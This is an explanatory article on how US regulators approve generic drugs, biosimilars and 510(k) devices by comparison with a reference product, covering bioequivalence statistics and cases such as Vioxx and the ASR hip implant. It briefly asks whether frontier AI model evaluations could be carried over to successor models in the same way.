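# Approving generics and biosimilars by comparison, and whether frontier AI models meet the same conditions

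## How a copied medicine can be approved without repeating the original trials

A generic drug is a copy of an approved medicine, usually sold by another company after the patents on the original expire. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines and calls the original the reference product. The company that developed the reference product ran clinical trials to show that it was safe and effective. Instead of repeating those trials, the maker of the generic shows that its product has the same active ingredient, strength, dosage form and route of administration, and that the ingredient reaches its site of action about as fast and in about the same amount. FDA relies on its earlier conclusions about the reference product for everything else.

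Most prescriptions in the United States are now filled with medicines approved this way. Generics make up over 90 percent of prescriptions dispensed and less than 13 percent of prescription drug costs, according to FDA (2026). The *2026 U.S. Generic & Biosimilar Medicines Savings Report* from the industry's trade association (AAM, 2026) puts them at 89 percent of prescriptions and 11.6 percent of spending in 2025. Their share of prescriptions was 19 percent in 1984, when Congress passed the law that opened this route to copies of newer drugs.

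### Copies before 1984

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required companies to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it, but not that it worked. According to Ball and Alenci's *Generic Drugs*, between 1938 and 1962 FDA let an existing application cover any drug identical, similar or related to the one it named, so a copy could be sold without its own approval.

In 1962 Congress added effectiveness to the conditions for approval, for copies as well as originals, and told FDA to determine whether the drugs it had passed as safe since 1938 worked. In 1968 FDA set up the Drug Efficacy Study Implementation, in which expert panels appointed by the National Academy of Sciences reviewed the available data and made recommendations on each drug's efficacy. Once FDA had accepted that an old drug worked, it saw little reason to make every manufacturer of a copy prove it again,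 so it created the abbreviated new drug application (ANDA). FDA based approval of an ANDA on the copy having the same active ingredient as the original and being bioequivalent to it, without new safety and efficacy data.

That route covered only drugs first marketed before 1962. FDA at first believed that the statute gave it no power to do the same for later drugs, so anyone copying one had to file a full application with full trials, even if the patent had long expired. The only alternative FDA offered was the "paper NDA", in which the applicant could cite published reports of other people's well-controlled studies. This helped very little. According to a committee report of the U.S. House of Representatives (1984), FDA estimated that satisfactory reports were missing for 85 percent of post-1962 drugs. About 150 such drugs were off patent and had no generic equivalent. Hutt (1999) told Congress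 that generics of post-1962 drugs were virtually shut out of the market for two decades.

The committee argued that repeating the trials would be wasteful, because the drug had already been through trials and FDA had found it safe and effective. It also argued that a new trial would be unethical, because some sick patients would get a placebo instead of a treatment known to work. The ethical argument applies only to trials that use a placebo, and a trial can instead compare the copy with the original so that every patient is treated. The argument about waste applies more generally, but it assumes that the copy is the same drug. FDA's finding was about one company's product, so a second company has to show that its tablet counts as the same drug. The 1984 law is largely a list of the requirements for showing this.

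### What the Hatch-Waxman Act changed

The law, formally the Drug Price Competition and Patent Term Restoration Act of 1984, is usually called Hatch-Waxman, after Senator Orrin Hatch and Representative Henry Waxman. Waxman had a bill to simplify generic approval, modelled on the ANDA that FDA already accepted for pre-1962 drugs. Hatch had a bill to restore some of the patent time companies lost while testing a drug and waiting for approval. Congress combined the two bills into a law that gave originators patent extensions and fixed periods free of generic competition. It also let generic makers use the ANDA regardless of when the original drug was approved, and begin testing before the patent expired, which a federal appeals court had barred that same year.

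The requirements now stand in section 355 of title 21 of the U.S. Code, which calls the reference product the "listed drug". An ANDA must contain:

- information showing that FDA has already approved the proposed uses for the reference product;
- information showing that the active ingredient is the same;
- information showing that the strength, the dosage form (tablet, injection, cream) and the route of administration are the same;
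- information showing that the copy is bioequivalent to the reference product;
- labeling that matches the reference product's, apart from differences that arise because another company makes the drug or because FDA has allowed a departure;
- the technical information that a full application would give on composition, manufacturing methods, facilities and controls;
- a statement about each patent that covers the reference product or its use.

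FDA may not require an abbreviated application to contain anything beyond this list, so it cannot ask for a trial in patients just because a reviewer would feel more comfortable with one. FDA must refuse a full application if it finds no "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, which the statute defines as evidence from adequate and well-controlled investigations. The grounds for refusing an ordinary ANDA are inadequate manufacturing, failure to show some element of sameness or bioequivalence, unsafe inactive ingredients, the reference product's loss of approval over safety or effectiveness, and a few others of that kind. They do not include failure to prove independently that the copy works.

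*The Abbreviated New Drug Application (ANDA), 505(b)(2) Applications, and Patent/Exclusivity Issues* (Nigam, 2020) defines bioequivalence as no significant difference in the rate and extent to which the drug becomes available at the site of action. That site is hard to sample in a living patient, so for a drug that travels in the bloodstream, researchers usually give healthy volunteers a single dose of each product on separate occasions and measure the drug in their blood. This is a study of pharmacokinetics (PK), meaning how the body absorbs, distributes, changes and removes a drug. Two numbers summarize the drug's concentration over time: the area under the curve (AUC), which measures total exposure, and the peak concentration (Cmax), which reflects how fast the drug enters the blood. The two products count as bioequivalent if the ratio between them, including its statistical margin, stays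 between 80 and 125 percent on both measures.

A generic tablet can have different fillers, binders and coatings from the reference product, and Nigam notes that a generic maker may choose a different formulation simply to avoid a patent. But the inactive ingredients in generic injections, eye products and products for the skin must usually match those in the reference product in kind and amount. A generic's label may also be shorter, because the maker can leave out a use that a patent still protects.

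The statute also limits how far a product can differ from the reference drug and still be approved by comparison. A company may petition FDA to accept an ANDA for a product with a different strength, dosage form or route of administration, or with one different active ingredient in a combination. FDA must deny the petition if showing that the changed product is safe and effective would require new investigations.

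Approval by this route is now routine. According to FDA's *Performance Report to Congress*, the agency approved 689 ANDAs in fiscal 2025 and tentatively approved another 250. Tentative approval means that the application meets the scientific requirements but a patent or exclusivity period still blocks final approval.

### The inference and its three conditions

The statute does not spell out the reasoning behind the list, but one can reconstruct it in four steps:

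1. The reference product is safe and effective in its approved uses.
2. The copy matches the reference product on a set of measured properties.
3. Those properties determine what the product does in patients.
4. So the copy is safe and effective in the same uses.

Let *m* be the measured properties of a product, *y* its clinical results, and *f* whatever in the body turns the first into the second, so that *y* = *f*(*m*). The original trials measured *y* for the reference product, and the comparison shows that *m* for the copy is close to *m* for the reference. To conclude that *y* is also close, we need the same *f* to govern both products, and we need small differences in *m* not to cause large differences in *y* over the range in question. Nobody has to know *f* in detail. For example, a generic maker need not understand why a sedative calms people, provided that its tablet calms them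 by the same means as the original.

Each of the first three steps depends on a condition.

The reference product must be well characterized, meaning that it has been studied thoroughly enough to establish what it consists of and what it does in patients. Without that knowledge, step 1 fails, and even a perfect match is worthless. Before the 1962 law, FDA had passed drugs as safe without reviewing whether they worked. A copy of an ineffective drug would also be ineffective, so FDA allowed the first ANDAs only for drugs whose effectiveness it had accepted after review. Step 2 also depends on this knowledge, because a laboratory must know which properties of the original matter before it can decide what to match.

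Equivalence must be measurable, which requires a test that can tell a good copy from a bad one and an agreed margin for how much the copy may differ from the original. Without such a test, step 2 fails because nobody can show that the copy matches, even if it does. This happens even with some ordinary drugs. A skin cream acts where the patient rubs it in and may hardly enter the blood, so AUC and Cmax are of little use for comparing a copy with the original. For many such products, FDA has relied on a clinical study in patients, which the abbreviated route is meant to avoid, while it looks for laboratory methods to replace such studies.

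The third condition is that the two products act by the same mechanism. If they don't, step 3 fails, and this can happen even when every measurement agrees. Suppose two drugs lower blood pressure by the same ten points, one by ridding the body of salt and water and the other by slowing the heart. They are equivalent on the measured property, but nobody would apply the first drug's safety record to the second, because the second drug's effects on the kidneys, the lungs or a pregnancy don't come from the drop in blood pressure and can't be detected by measuring it. FDA would rightly ask for full trials of the second drug.

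An ordinary generic meets the third condition with almost no extra evidence. Its active ingredient is the same molecule as the original's, and identical molecules have the same effects when they reach the same place in the body at the same concentration. Chemical tests establish which molecule the generic contains, and the blood study measures how much of it reaches the blood and how fast. This leaves little for a clinical trial to find out, apart from occasional problems with an inactive ingredient or a badly made batch, and the ANDA has separate requirements for both. The argument is so strong here because a laboratory can verify that the active ingredient is the same.

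### Small molecules and biologics

Diazepam, the tranquilizer that Roche sold as Valium, was one of the best sellers that the House committee expected generic makers to copy. Its molecule has 33 atoms, and its structure is simple enough to draw by hand. Chemists make it by a fixed series of reactions, and standard instruments can confirm that a sample is diazepam and detect traces of impurities. Drugs like this are called small molecules.

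Trastuzumab, which Genentech first sold as Herceptin, is an antibody that treats some breast cancers. It is a biologic, a medicine made in or from living systems, and each molecule has about 20,000 atoms. Manufacturers insert the gene for the antibody into hamster cells, grow the cells in tanks and purify the protein that the cells release. The cells attach slightly different chains of sugar to the protein each time, so a vial holds a mixture of closely related molecules. The mixture varies a little from batch to batch, even at the company that invented the drug. A second manufacturer has to start from its own cell line and process, so it will end up with a slightly different mixture.

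Molecules such as liraglutide, a short protein-like chain (a peptide) that treats diabetes and obesity, fall between the two. FDA approved the first generic version of liraglutide in December 2024 as a full generic, with the same requirement of sameness as any other. According to the agency's performance report, showing that sameness took more work than for an ordinary small molecule and required new research. FDA scientists developed more sensitive ways to compare how the chains clump together in solution, and outside researchers worked on how to judge whether the impurities might provoke an immune reaction.

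A copy of a large protein cannot meet the 1984 standard. The Congressional Research Service (2017), which advises Congress, explains that biologics are more complex than chemical drugs in composition and manufacture, so a copy will not be an exact replica. The Biologics Price Competition and Innovation Act (BPCIA), which became law in March 2010 as part of the Affordable Care Act, therefore set a different test for approving a copy as a biosimilar. The applicant must provide data showing that its product is "highly similar" to the reference product, allowing for minor differences in clinically inactive components. The definition in the U.S. Code's *Regulation of biological products* also requires that there be no clinically meaningful differences between the two.

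Moving from "same" to "highly similar" makes step 2 a matter of degree. The applicant compares a long list of quality attributes (measurable physical, chemical or biological properties, such as potency or the pattern of attached sugars) and will find that some of them differ. Step 3 can no longer rely on the two products being identical, so someone must argue that each remaining difference does not matter to patients. That argument requires a good understanding of how the protein works, and sometimes clinical data as well.

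### The same question for AI models

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Its developer trains it by adjusting an enormous set of numbers, the weights, until it does well on the training data and tasks. The weights and the architecture (the layout of the calculation) together determine what the model computes. Developers often train an existing model further, which is called fine-tuning and changes the weights again. Developers and outside testers run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. In a test or a product, the model normally runs inside a harness, the software that supplies it with tools, memory and instructions, and a different harness can change the results even when the weights stay the same. New versions arrive every few months, and thorough safety evaluation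 is slow and expensive, so developers have much the same reason as generic makers to want to rely on earlier work. The question is whether comparing a changed or successor model with an earlier one could justify applying the earlier findings to it, as comparison with a reference product does for a generic. The answer may differ between a new harness, a light fine-tune and a model trained from scratch, because each change affects the three conditions differently.

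## What the reference product contributes

Nearly everything doctors know about a generic comes from the reference product, apart from the results of a short study in a few dozen healthy volunteers. For a widely used drug such as duloxetine, they know a great deal. Eli Lilly sold duloxetine as Cymbalta, first for depression and later for several kinds of pain, and many companies now make copies.

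### Duloxetine before its first generic

Lilly tested duloxetine in animals before giving it to people. Toxicology studies look for the harms a drug can do and the doses at which they start. For duloxetine, they included feeding the drug to mice and rats for two years to check for cancer. Female mice on the highest dose developed more liver tumors than untreated mice, while the rats showed no increase.

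Lilly also had to find the right dose for people. Its trials in depression covered 40 to 120 mg a day, and according to the approved label, there is no evidence that doses above 60 mg a day work better. A generic maker doesn't have to repeat this work, because it copies the dosage strengths as well as the molecule.

The main evidence that duloxetine relieves depression came from four trials, each lasting eight or nine weeks, with 1,059 patients in total. Each trial randomly assigned patients to duloxetine or a placebo, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew which it was. Lilly's wider safety data covered 2,418 patients with depression who took the drug, 1,279 of them in a study that followed patients for up to a year. FDA reviewed this evidence and approved Cymbalta in August 2004, with a label setting out its use, doses and known side effects, and which patients should avoid it.

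Even 2,418 patients are too few to reveal a rare harm. If none of *n* patients suffers a particular harm, the true rate could still, at 95 percent confidence, be as high as about 3/*n*. For 2,418 patients, that is about 1 in 800. A reaction that affects one patient in 10,000 would probably not appear before approval, yet it would harm about 100 of the first million people treated.

This is why the years after approval also provide evidence. Doctors and patients report suspected side effects to FDA or to the manufacturer, which must pass them on. In 2005, after reports of liver injury, Lilly warned doctors against prescribing Cymbalta to people with chronic liver disease or heavy alcohol use. Such reports are more useful for detecting a risk than for measuring it, since nobody knows how many cases go unreported. They work best for unusual injuries. If a drug causes a few more heart attacks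 among older patients, their doctors are unlikely to suspect it, because older patients also have heart attacks without the drug.

Lilly went on to test duloxetine in other conditions. FDA approved it for diabetic nerve pain in September 2004, after two 12-week trials with 791 patients, and later for anxiety, fibromyalgia, and chronic muscle and joint pain. FDA approved the first generics, from six companies, in December 2013. By then duloxetine had been on the market for more than nine years, far longer than developers usually keep a frontier AI model before replacing it.

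Not every reference product was approved on this much evidence. Since 1997 the law has let FDA accept one adequate trial plus confirmatory evidence, where it had generally expected at least two trials. FDA issued a revised draft of its guidance on what counts as confirmatory evidence in June 2026, according to Big Molecule Watch's *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026). The requirements for a generic are the same however many trials the original had, so a generic of a thinly tested drug relies on the same limited evidence, even if its blood levels closely match the original's.

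### The Orange Book

FDA keeps a public list of approved drugs, known as the Orange Book. In the 1970s, states were passing laws to encourage pharmacists to dispense cheaper equivalents, and many asked FDA which products were safe to swap. According to the *Orange Book Preface*, FDA could not serve each state separately, so it drew up one list on common criteria and published the first edition in October 1980. The 1984 law required FDA to publish such a list. A drug qualifies if FDA has approved it and the approval has not ended for reasons of safety or effectiveness.

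The Orange Book also identifies the reference listed drug, FDA's formal name for the reference product. This is normally a product with its own full application. In its draft guidance *Evaluation of Therapeutic Equivalence* (2022), FDA explains that it generally does not give generics this status, because their applications contain no independent finding of safety and effectiveness for another generic to rely on. The exceptions are copies that FDA approved before 1984, one of which is still the reference listed drug for acetaminophen with codeine tablets.

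For drugs available from more than one manufacturer, the Orange Book generally gives a therapeutic equivalence code. Two products are therapeutically equivalent if they meet the requirements for sameness and bioequivalence and are expected to have the same clinical effect and safety profile when patients use them as the label directs. The term doesn't cover different drugs for the same condition, so FDA would not rate morphine and meperidine as equivalent even though both treat pain.

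A code that starts with A means that FDA considers the product equivalent to the others in its group. AA is for ordinary dosage forms with no known or suspected bioequivalence problem, though oral ones must still pass a laboratory test. AB means that adequate evidence has resolved an actual or potential bioequivalence problem. A code that starts with B means that FDA does not currently consider the product equivalent. For instance, an extended-release tablet without a suitable bioequivalence study gets BC, because companies rarely slow a drug's release in the same way.

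Sometimes one drug has two reference products. Adalat CC and Procardia XL are both extended-release tablets of nifedipine, a blood pressure drug, but they are not bioequivalent. FDA codes Adalat CC as AB1 and Procardia XL as AB2, and each generic gets the code of the product its maker compared it with. A pharmacist can therefore treat an AB1 generic as equivalent to Adalat CC but not to Procardia XL, even though all three have the same labeled ingredient and strength.

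FDA can change a generic's code later. If it finds serious problems at a facility that tested the generic, it may move the product from AB to BX, which means that the data are insufficient to judge equivalence. It may also change the ratings of existing generics if the original product changes, for example in its dosing interval, unless the generics' makers supply data showing that their products are still equivalent.

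FDA published its latest guidance on these codes, *Evaluation of Therapeutic Equivalence* (2026), in August 2026. Eglovitch's *Therapeutic equivalence* (2026) describes it as little changed from the 2022 draft. The main addition concerns "505(b)(2)" applications, in which a company relies partly on FDA's earlier findings and partly on its own studies. FDA does not routinely assign codes to these products, but the maker can now request one through a statutory process if the product differs from the listed drug only in inactive ingredients that FDA would not permit in an ordinary generic.

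### One reference for every generic

Suppose the original produces an average exposure (AUC) of 100, generic A produces 90, and generic B produces 110. Both generics can pass if their studies are precise enough to keep the whole margin of error between 80 and 125. But B's exposure is 22 percent higher than A's (110/90 = 1.22). If B's maker had used A as the reference, B would almost certainly have failed, because the upper part of its margin of error would have had to fit between 122 and 125 percent of A's exposure.

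Bioequivalence does not carry over from one pair of products to the next, which is the practical reason for comparing every generic with the same product. If each new company could copy the previous copy, and each copy ended up 10 percent higher than the last, the first would be at 110 percent of the original, the second at 121 and the third at 133. The third would be outside the limits even though every step passed. With a common reference the errors don't accumulate, because every generic has to meet the same limits against the original.

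But A and B can differ from each other more than either differs from the original, even though both were compared with it. FDA gives both the same AB code and considers them equivalent, and a pharmacist may switch a patient from one to the other even if no one has compared the two directly. A 22 percent difference in exposure would matter little for most drugs, but it could matter for a few with a narrow gap between too little and too much.

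A generic maker cannot test its tablet against an original that is no longer sold. FDA therefore distinguishes the reference listed drug from the reference standard, the product that applicants must use in their bioequivalence studies in people. These are usually the same product, but if the original left the market for reasons unrelated to safety or effectiveness, FDA may choose an equivalent generic as the standard. FDA's *Reference Listed Drugs by ANDA Reference Standard List* (2026) contains 38 pages of generics that serve as standards. One is Ajanta Pharma's 60 mg duloxetine capsule, which FDA approved in January 2017. A company that wants to copy duloxetine today must test its capsule against Ajanta's, though the reference listed drug is still Cymbalta.

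The original keeps its legal role. As FDA put it in a draft guidance reported by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, applicants must compare their labeling and formulation with the reference listed drug and not with the standard. The finding of safety and effectiveness also still comes from the original's trials. Only the measurement has moved, but that does let in one step of the chain described above. If the standard happened to be at 110 percent of the original, a new generic at 110 percent of the standard would be at 121. FDA limits the problem by generally choosing a single standard for everyone, and errors in opposite directions would partly cancel. If the standard also disappears, though, FDA has to choose another, and that can add another step. (A biologic reference can drift even while it remains on sale, because its own manufacturer changes how it makes it.)

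### A perfect copy of a harmful drug

Even a good comparison can't reveal a harm that both products share. Such a harm can be large, as it was with rofecoxib, a painkiller Merck sold as Vioxx. The drug was meant to be gentler on the stomach than older anti-inflammatory drugs, and FDA approved it in May 1999. About 5,000 patients had taken it in studies before approval, and those studies showed no increase in heart attacks or strokes.

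The first warning came from VIGOR, a trial Merck ran to show rofecoxib's benefit for the stomach. It compared rofecoxib with an older drug, naproxen, in 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. Heart attacks occurred in 0.4 percent of patients on rofecoxib and 0.1 percent on naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart, and the trial could not rule this out because it had no placebo group. FDA added the findings to the label in 2002, and the drug stayed on sale.

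A second trial, APPROVe, settled the question by comparing rofecoxib with a placebo in 2,586 patients over about three years. It was designed to test whether the drug could prevent polyps in the bowel. Bresalier and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2005 that 46 patients on rofecoxib had a heart attack, stroke or other event caused by a clot, against 26 on placebo, or 1.50 events per 100 patients per year against 0.78. Merck had already withdrawn Vioxx worldwide on September 30, 2004. David Graham, a safety researcher at FDA, and his colleagues later estimated that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The range is wide because they had to apply risks from particular groups of patients to everyone who had taken the drug.

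Suppose a generic maker had copied rofecoxib in 2002 and matched its blood levels exactly. The extra risk in APPROVe was about seven events per 1,000 patients per year, so a study of 30 healthy people taking single doses could not have detected it. A larger study comparing the copy with Vioxx wouldn't have helped either, because both groups would have had the same extra heart attacks. A stricter equivalence test would only have guaranteed that the copy was as dangerous as Vioxx. In fact, Indian companies were already selling copies of rofecoxib, and India banned the drug in December 2004.

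India could act without a separate trial of each Indian brand. If two products are the same drug, evidence of a problem with one applies to the other, and US law applies this principle. When FDA withdraws a reference product's approval on grounds of safety or effectiveness, or determines that the company stopped selling it for such reasons, it must remove the product from the Orange Book and withdraw or suspend the approvals of generics that relied on it. The generic makers get notice and a chance to object. If the company stopped selling the original for commercial reasons, the generics stay on the market.

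FDA often asks companies to act before it completes the formal steps. In November 2010 it asked Xanodyne to stop selling propoxyphene, an opioid painkiller that had been on the market since 1957, after a study found that ordinary doses could disturb the heart's rhythm. Xanodyne agreed, and FDA asked the generic makers to withdraw their versions too. The drug's safety had remained unsettled after more than fifty years of use. Long use gives people more chances to discover a harm, but someone still has to run a study that can detect it.

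### When the reference is itself a copy

Medical devices in the United States have their own form of approval by comparison, called 510(k) after the section of the law that created it. The maker must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. The two devices must have the same intended use. Their technology may differ only if the differences raise no new kinds of questions about safety and effectiveness and the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

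Unlike a drug's reference product, the predicate may itself have reached the market through 510(k). Its own predicate may have done the same, and the chain can go back to a device that was on sale before 1976, when Congress first gave FDA broad power over devices. No one had to test that first device in a proper trial. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court observed that the 510(k) process focuses on equivalence rather than safety. A drug withdrawn for safety reasons can't serve as a reference, but a device that its maker has voluntarily recalled can still serve as a predicate unless FDA has removed it from the market or a court has found it in violation of the law.

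The best-known failure is the ASR XL, a hip implant made by DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson. In most artificial hips, a metal or ceramic ball turns in a plastic socket. In the ASR XL both surfaces were metal, which was supposed to last longer. DePuy combined a conventional stem with a cup it had designed for a different operation, in which the surgeon caps the top of the thigh bone instead of replacing it. FDA cleared the implant in 2005 without a clinical trial. In 2013, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced its predecessors in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and found 95 earlier devices going back more than five decades, including some metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had already abandoned.

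In patients, the metal surfaces shed particles of cobalt and chromium that damaged the surrounding tissue. DePuy recalled the implant in August 2010, after surgeons had put ASR hips into about 93,000 people worldwide. Data from the registry for England and Wales had shown that about 13 percent of patients with the ASR XL needed a second operation, called a revision, within five years. The British benchmark at the time was no more than 10 percent within ten years.

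Other metal-on-metal hips also did badly. In a 2012 *Lancet* paper, Smith and colleagues analyzed more than 400,000 hip replacements from the same registry. Among younger women, 6.1 percent of those with a 46 mm metal-on-metal hip needed a revision within five years, compared with 1.6 percent of those with a 28 mm metal ball in a plastic socket. Patients were not randomly assigned to implants, so differences between the patients could account for some of the gap, but a nearly fourfold difference is hard to explain that way.

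An Institute of Medicine committee concluded in 2011 that 510(k) could not reliably check safety and effectiveness, because most of the original predicates had never been assessed for either. It advised Congress to replace the process, but FDA did not support doing so. The usual defence is that most devices on this route carry moderate risk and change in small steps. A full trial for every new catheter or infusion pump would be expensive and delay useful improvements, and FDA can still demand laboratory or clinical data when it is concerned about a difference. Ralph Hall, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, found that more than 99.5 percent of 510(k) submissions had not led to a recall in the most serious class between 2005 and 2009.

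Critics Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011) counted 113 of the most serious recalls over the same years and found that 80 of the devices, or 71 percent, had come through 510(k). This is weaker evidence against 510(k) than it sounds, because FDA clears thousands of devices a year that way and approves only a few dozen new ones through its full route, premarket approval. But Hall's figure is only partly reassuring, because a recall requires somebody to notice the problem. With the ASR XL, that took five years and a national registry, which the United States did not have.

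Defenders can also fairly say that metal-on-metal hips were meant to use this route only temporarily. The 1976 law put them in the highest risk class and allowed 510(k) only until FDA called for full applications, which it did in 2016. No metal-on-metal total hip replacement with full FDA approval is now sold in the United States.

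## How bioequivalence is measured

The test that a generic tablet must pass on AUC and Cmax dates from the 1980s and has changed little since, except for drugs that are unusually variable or risky.

### A study in two periods

The usual study is called a crossover study, in which every volunteer takes both products. The current rules for ordinary tablets and capsules are in ICH's *Bioequivalence for Immediate-Release Solid Oral Dosage Forms* (2024), known as M13A. ICH is the International Council for Harmonisation, through which drug regulators and companies agree on common technical guidelines.

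Suppose a company recruits 24 adults. Such studies normally use healthy people, preferably non-smokers who are neither very thin nor very heavy. The company randomly assigns half to take the generic first and half to take the reference product first. After fasting for at least eight hours, each person swallows a single dose with a glass of water, then eats nothing for another four hours. Staff draw blood just before the dose, frequently around the expected peak in the drug's concentration, and less often after that. They normally continue for at least three half-lives. A half-life is the time it takes for the amount of drug in the body to fall by half.

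The volunteers then wait at least five half-lives for the drug to leave their bodies. After five half-lives of this washout, about 3 percent (1/32) of the drug remains. They then take the other product under the same conditions. If the drug concentration in a volunteer's blood before the second dose is more than 5 percent of their peak after it, the company must leave that volunteer's second period out of the main analysis.

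Each person now has two curves of concentration against time, and the analyst reads Cmax off each one. To find the AUC, the analyst averages each pair of neighboring concentrations, multiplies each average by the time between them and adds up the results. If the concentration is 40 nanograms per milliliter at one hour and 60 at two hours, that hour adds 50 to the total.

ICH also restricts which tablets and data the company can use. The generic tablets should usually come from a batch of at least 100,000 units or a tenth of the production scale, whichever is larger, because a small batch made with special care could differ from the tablets later sold. Their measured drug content should be within 5 percent of the reference batch's. At least 12 people must provide usable data, and the company can't drop someone's results just because they look extreme.

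### Why blood levels can stand in for clinical effect

A tablet must break up and dissolve, and the drug must pass through the gut wall and the liver before it reaches the general circulation. The manufacturer's choices about fillers, coatings and compression mostly affect these early steps. Once the drug is in the blood, its behavior depends on the patient and on the molecule, which is the same in both products. Equal concentrations in the blood over time should therefore produce equal effects.

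Blood levels are also a more sensitive measure than clinical results. A patient's depression or blood pressure changes for many reasons, so a modest difference in absorption could easily go unnoticed in a trial. Similarly, ICH recommends single doses in healthy volunteers because other illnesses and medicines would add variation unrelated to the tablets. It also prefers measuring the drug itself rather than its breakdown products, because the drug's own curve usually shows differences between tablets more clearly.

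This comparison can miss some problems. *Bioequivalence of Generic Drugs* (Andrade, 2015) points out that a patient may be allergic to an inactive ingredient that only one of the products contains. Healthy volunteers may also absorb a drug differently from patients. For example, some drugs dissolve only in an acidic stomach, and the original may contain an ingredient that compensates for low acidity. A generic without that ingredient could match the original in healthy volunteers but not in patients taking acid-reducing medicine. In such cases, ICH may call for a further study in which volunteers also take an acid reducer.

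Food can cause a similar problem. ICH considers one fasting study enough for most products. But some poorly soluble drugs need complex formulations to be absorbed, and a meal may affect two such formulations differently. For these drugs, the company must also test the products after a high-fat breakfast of 900 to 1,000 calories.

### Each person as their own control

People handle the same dose differently, and Andrade notes that their pharmacokinetic values commonly vary tenfold or more. Comparing one group on the generic with another on the original would mix these differences between people with any difference between the tablets.

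The crossover design removes most of this variation. Let *D* be the dose, *F* the fraction of it that reaches the blood, and *CL* the person's clearance, which is the volume of blood that the body clears of drug per hour. The body removes drug at a rate equal to clearance times concentration, so over the whole study it removes *CL* × AUC. All the drug that gets in eventually comes out, which gives:

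AUC = *F* × *D* / *CL*

If a person's clearance is the same on both occasions and the doses are equal, dividing the generic's AUC by the reference's AUC cancels both *D* and *CL*. This leaves the ratio of the two fractions absorbed, which is what the study is meant to measure.

A person's clearance and absorption change somewhat from day to day, even with the same tablet. This within-subject variation largely determines how many volunteers a crossover study needs. Randomizing the order in which each volunteer takes the two products prevents any change between periods that affects all volunteers from favoring either product.

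If the variation is 20 percent within a person and 50 percent across people, a crossover study of 24 volunteers is about as precise as a study of 250 people who each take only one product. Companies use separate groups mainly when a drug stays in the body for a very long time, because a drug with a half-life of 30 days, for example, would need a five-month washout.

### Why the data are on a logarithmic scale

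The equation for AUC multiplies and divides, but standard statistical methods assume that effects add up. Taking logarithms turns one into the other:

ln AUC = ln *F* + ln *D* − ln *CL*

FDA's *Statistical Procedures for Bioequivalence Studies Using a Standard Two-Treatment Crossover Design* (1992) gives this as its main technical argument, and much the same applies to Cmax. Logarithms are also practical because doctors care about whether a generic delivers 10 percent less drug, not 10 units less, and a difference between two logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio. Analysts therefore average the logarithms for each product, subtract one average from the other and convert the difference back, which gives the ratio of the two products' geometric means.

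FDA also mentions that AUC and Cmax tend to be skewed, with a few very high values that logarithms bring closer to the rest, but it considers this a weaker argument. The skew comes mostly from differences between people, which a crossover study largely cancels out, and 20 or 30 volunteers are too few to show the shape of the distribution.

### The two one-sided tests

An ordinary clinical trial starts by assuming that two treatments have the same effect and looks for evidence that they differ. This puts the burden of proof in the wrong place for bioequivalence, because a small, careless study will rarely find a significant difference, and a company could "prove" equivalence by doing poor research.

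For years, companies and regulators tried to fix this by adding a condition. A study had to find no significant difference and also have an estimated 80 percent chance of detecting one as large as the permitted limit. In *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (1987), Schuirmann, a statistician at FDA, showed that this method could reject a study for being more precise. Suppose the permitted difference is 20 units. A study that found a difference of 10 units would pass with a standard error of 6 but fail with a standard error of 2, because the smaller error makes the difference statistically significant. Yet the more precise study gives much stronger evidence that the true difference is below 20.

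Schuirmann's alternative starts by assuming that the products are *not* equivalent and makes the company disprove it. There are two ways to be non-equivalent, so there are two tests. One asks whether the data rule out a generic that delivers too little, and the other whether they rule out one that delivers too much. With the present limits, and with *d* for the observed difference between the average logarithms, the company must show both that

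(*d* − ln 0.80) / SE ≥ *t*  and  (ln 1.25 − *d*) / SE ≥ *t*

SE is the standard error of *d*. In a balanced crossover study of *n* people, it equals *s*√(2/*n*), where *s* is the within-subject standard deviation on the logarithmic scale. The threshold *t* is the critical value for a test at the 5 percent level, about 1.7 for a study of 24 people.

Passing both tests is the same as having the whole 90 percent confidence interval for the ratio inside the limits. The interval is 90 percent instead of the usual 95 because it leaves 5 percent at each end, one end for each test. The chance of wrongly passing a product is still at most 5 percent, since its true average can't be both too low and too high. Schuirmann calculated that under the older method this chance could reach 12 percent in larger studies. An imprecise study now makes a company's product less likely to pass, because a wide interval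 won't fit between the limits.

### Where 80 and 125 come from

How large a difference is acceptable is a matter of judgment. Schuirmann wrote that experts in medicine and biopharmaceutics set the limits, "not … the statistician". FDA used 20 percent in either direction for a broad range of drugs because it believed a smaller difference in exposure would rarely matter to patients. Its 1992 guidance described both the range and the 5 percent error rate as judgments by its Division of Bioequivalence. Nobody had derived the 20 percent figure from each drug's relationship between exposure and response.

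The range was at first 80 to 120 percent. On a logarithmic scale, 80 percent is further from 100 than 120 is, so, as FDA explained, a generic would have had its best chance of passing if it delivered about 98 percent of the original drug's exposure, not 100. Changing the upper limit to 125 fixed this, since 1/0.80 = 1.25. The result also no longer depends on which product goes on top of the ratio. The limits are usually written as 80.00 to 125.00 percent, which makes clear that a company can't round 79.96 up to 80.0.

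### A worked example

Take the 24 volunteers again, and suppose that the drug's within-subject variation is 20 percent. The calculation for AUC is:

1. On the logarithmic scale, *s* = √ln(1 + 0.20²) = 0.198.
2. The standard error is 0.198 × √(2/24) = 0.0572.
3. The threshold *t*, for a study of this size, is 1.717, so the margin of error is 1.717 × 0.0572 = 0.098.
4. Converted back from logarithms, this margin is a factor of *e*^0.098 = 1.103.

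If the observed ratio is 0.95, dividing and multiplying by 1.103 gives an interval of 86.1 to 104.8 percent. The generic passes on AUC and must also pass on Cmax. If the observed ratio is 0.88, the interval is 79.8 to 97.1 percent, and the generic fails because the lower end is below 80 percent. In a study like this, only observed ratios between about 0.883 and 1.133 can pass.

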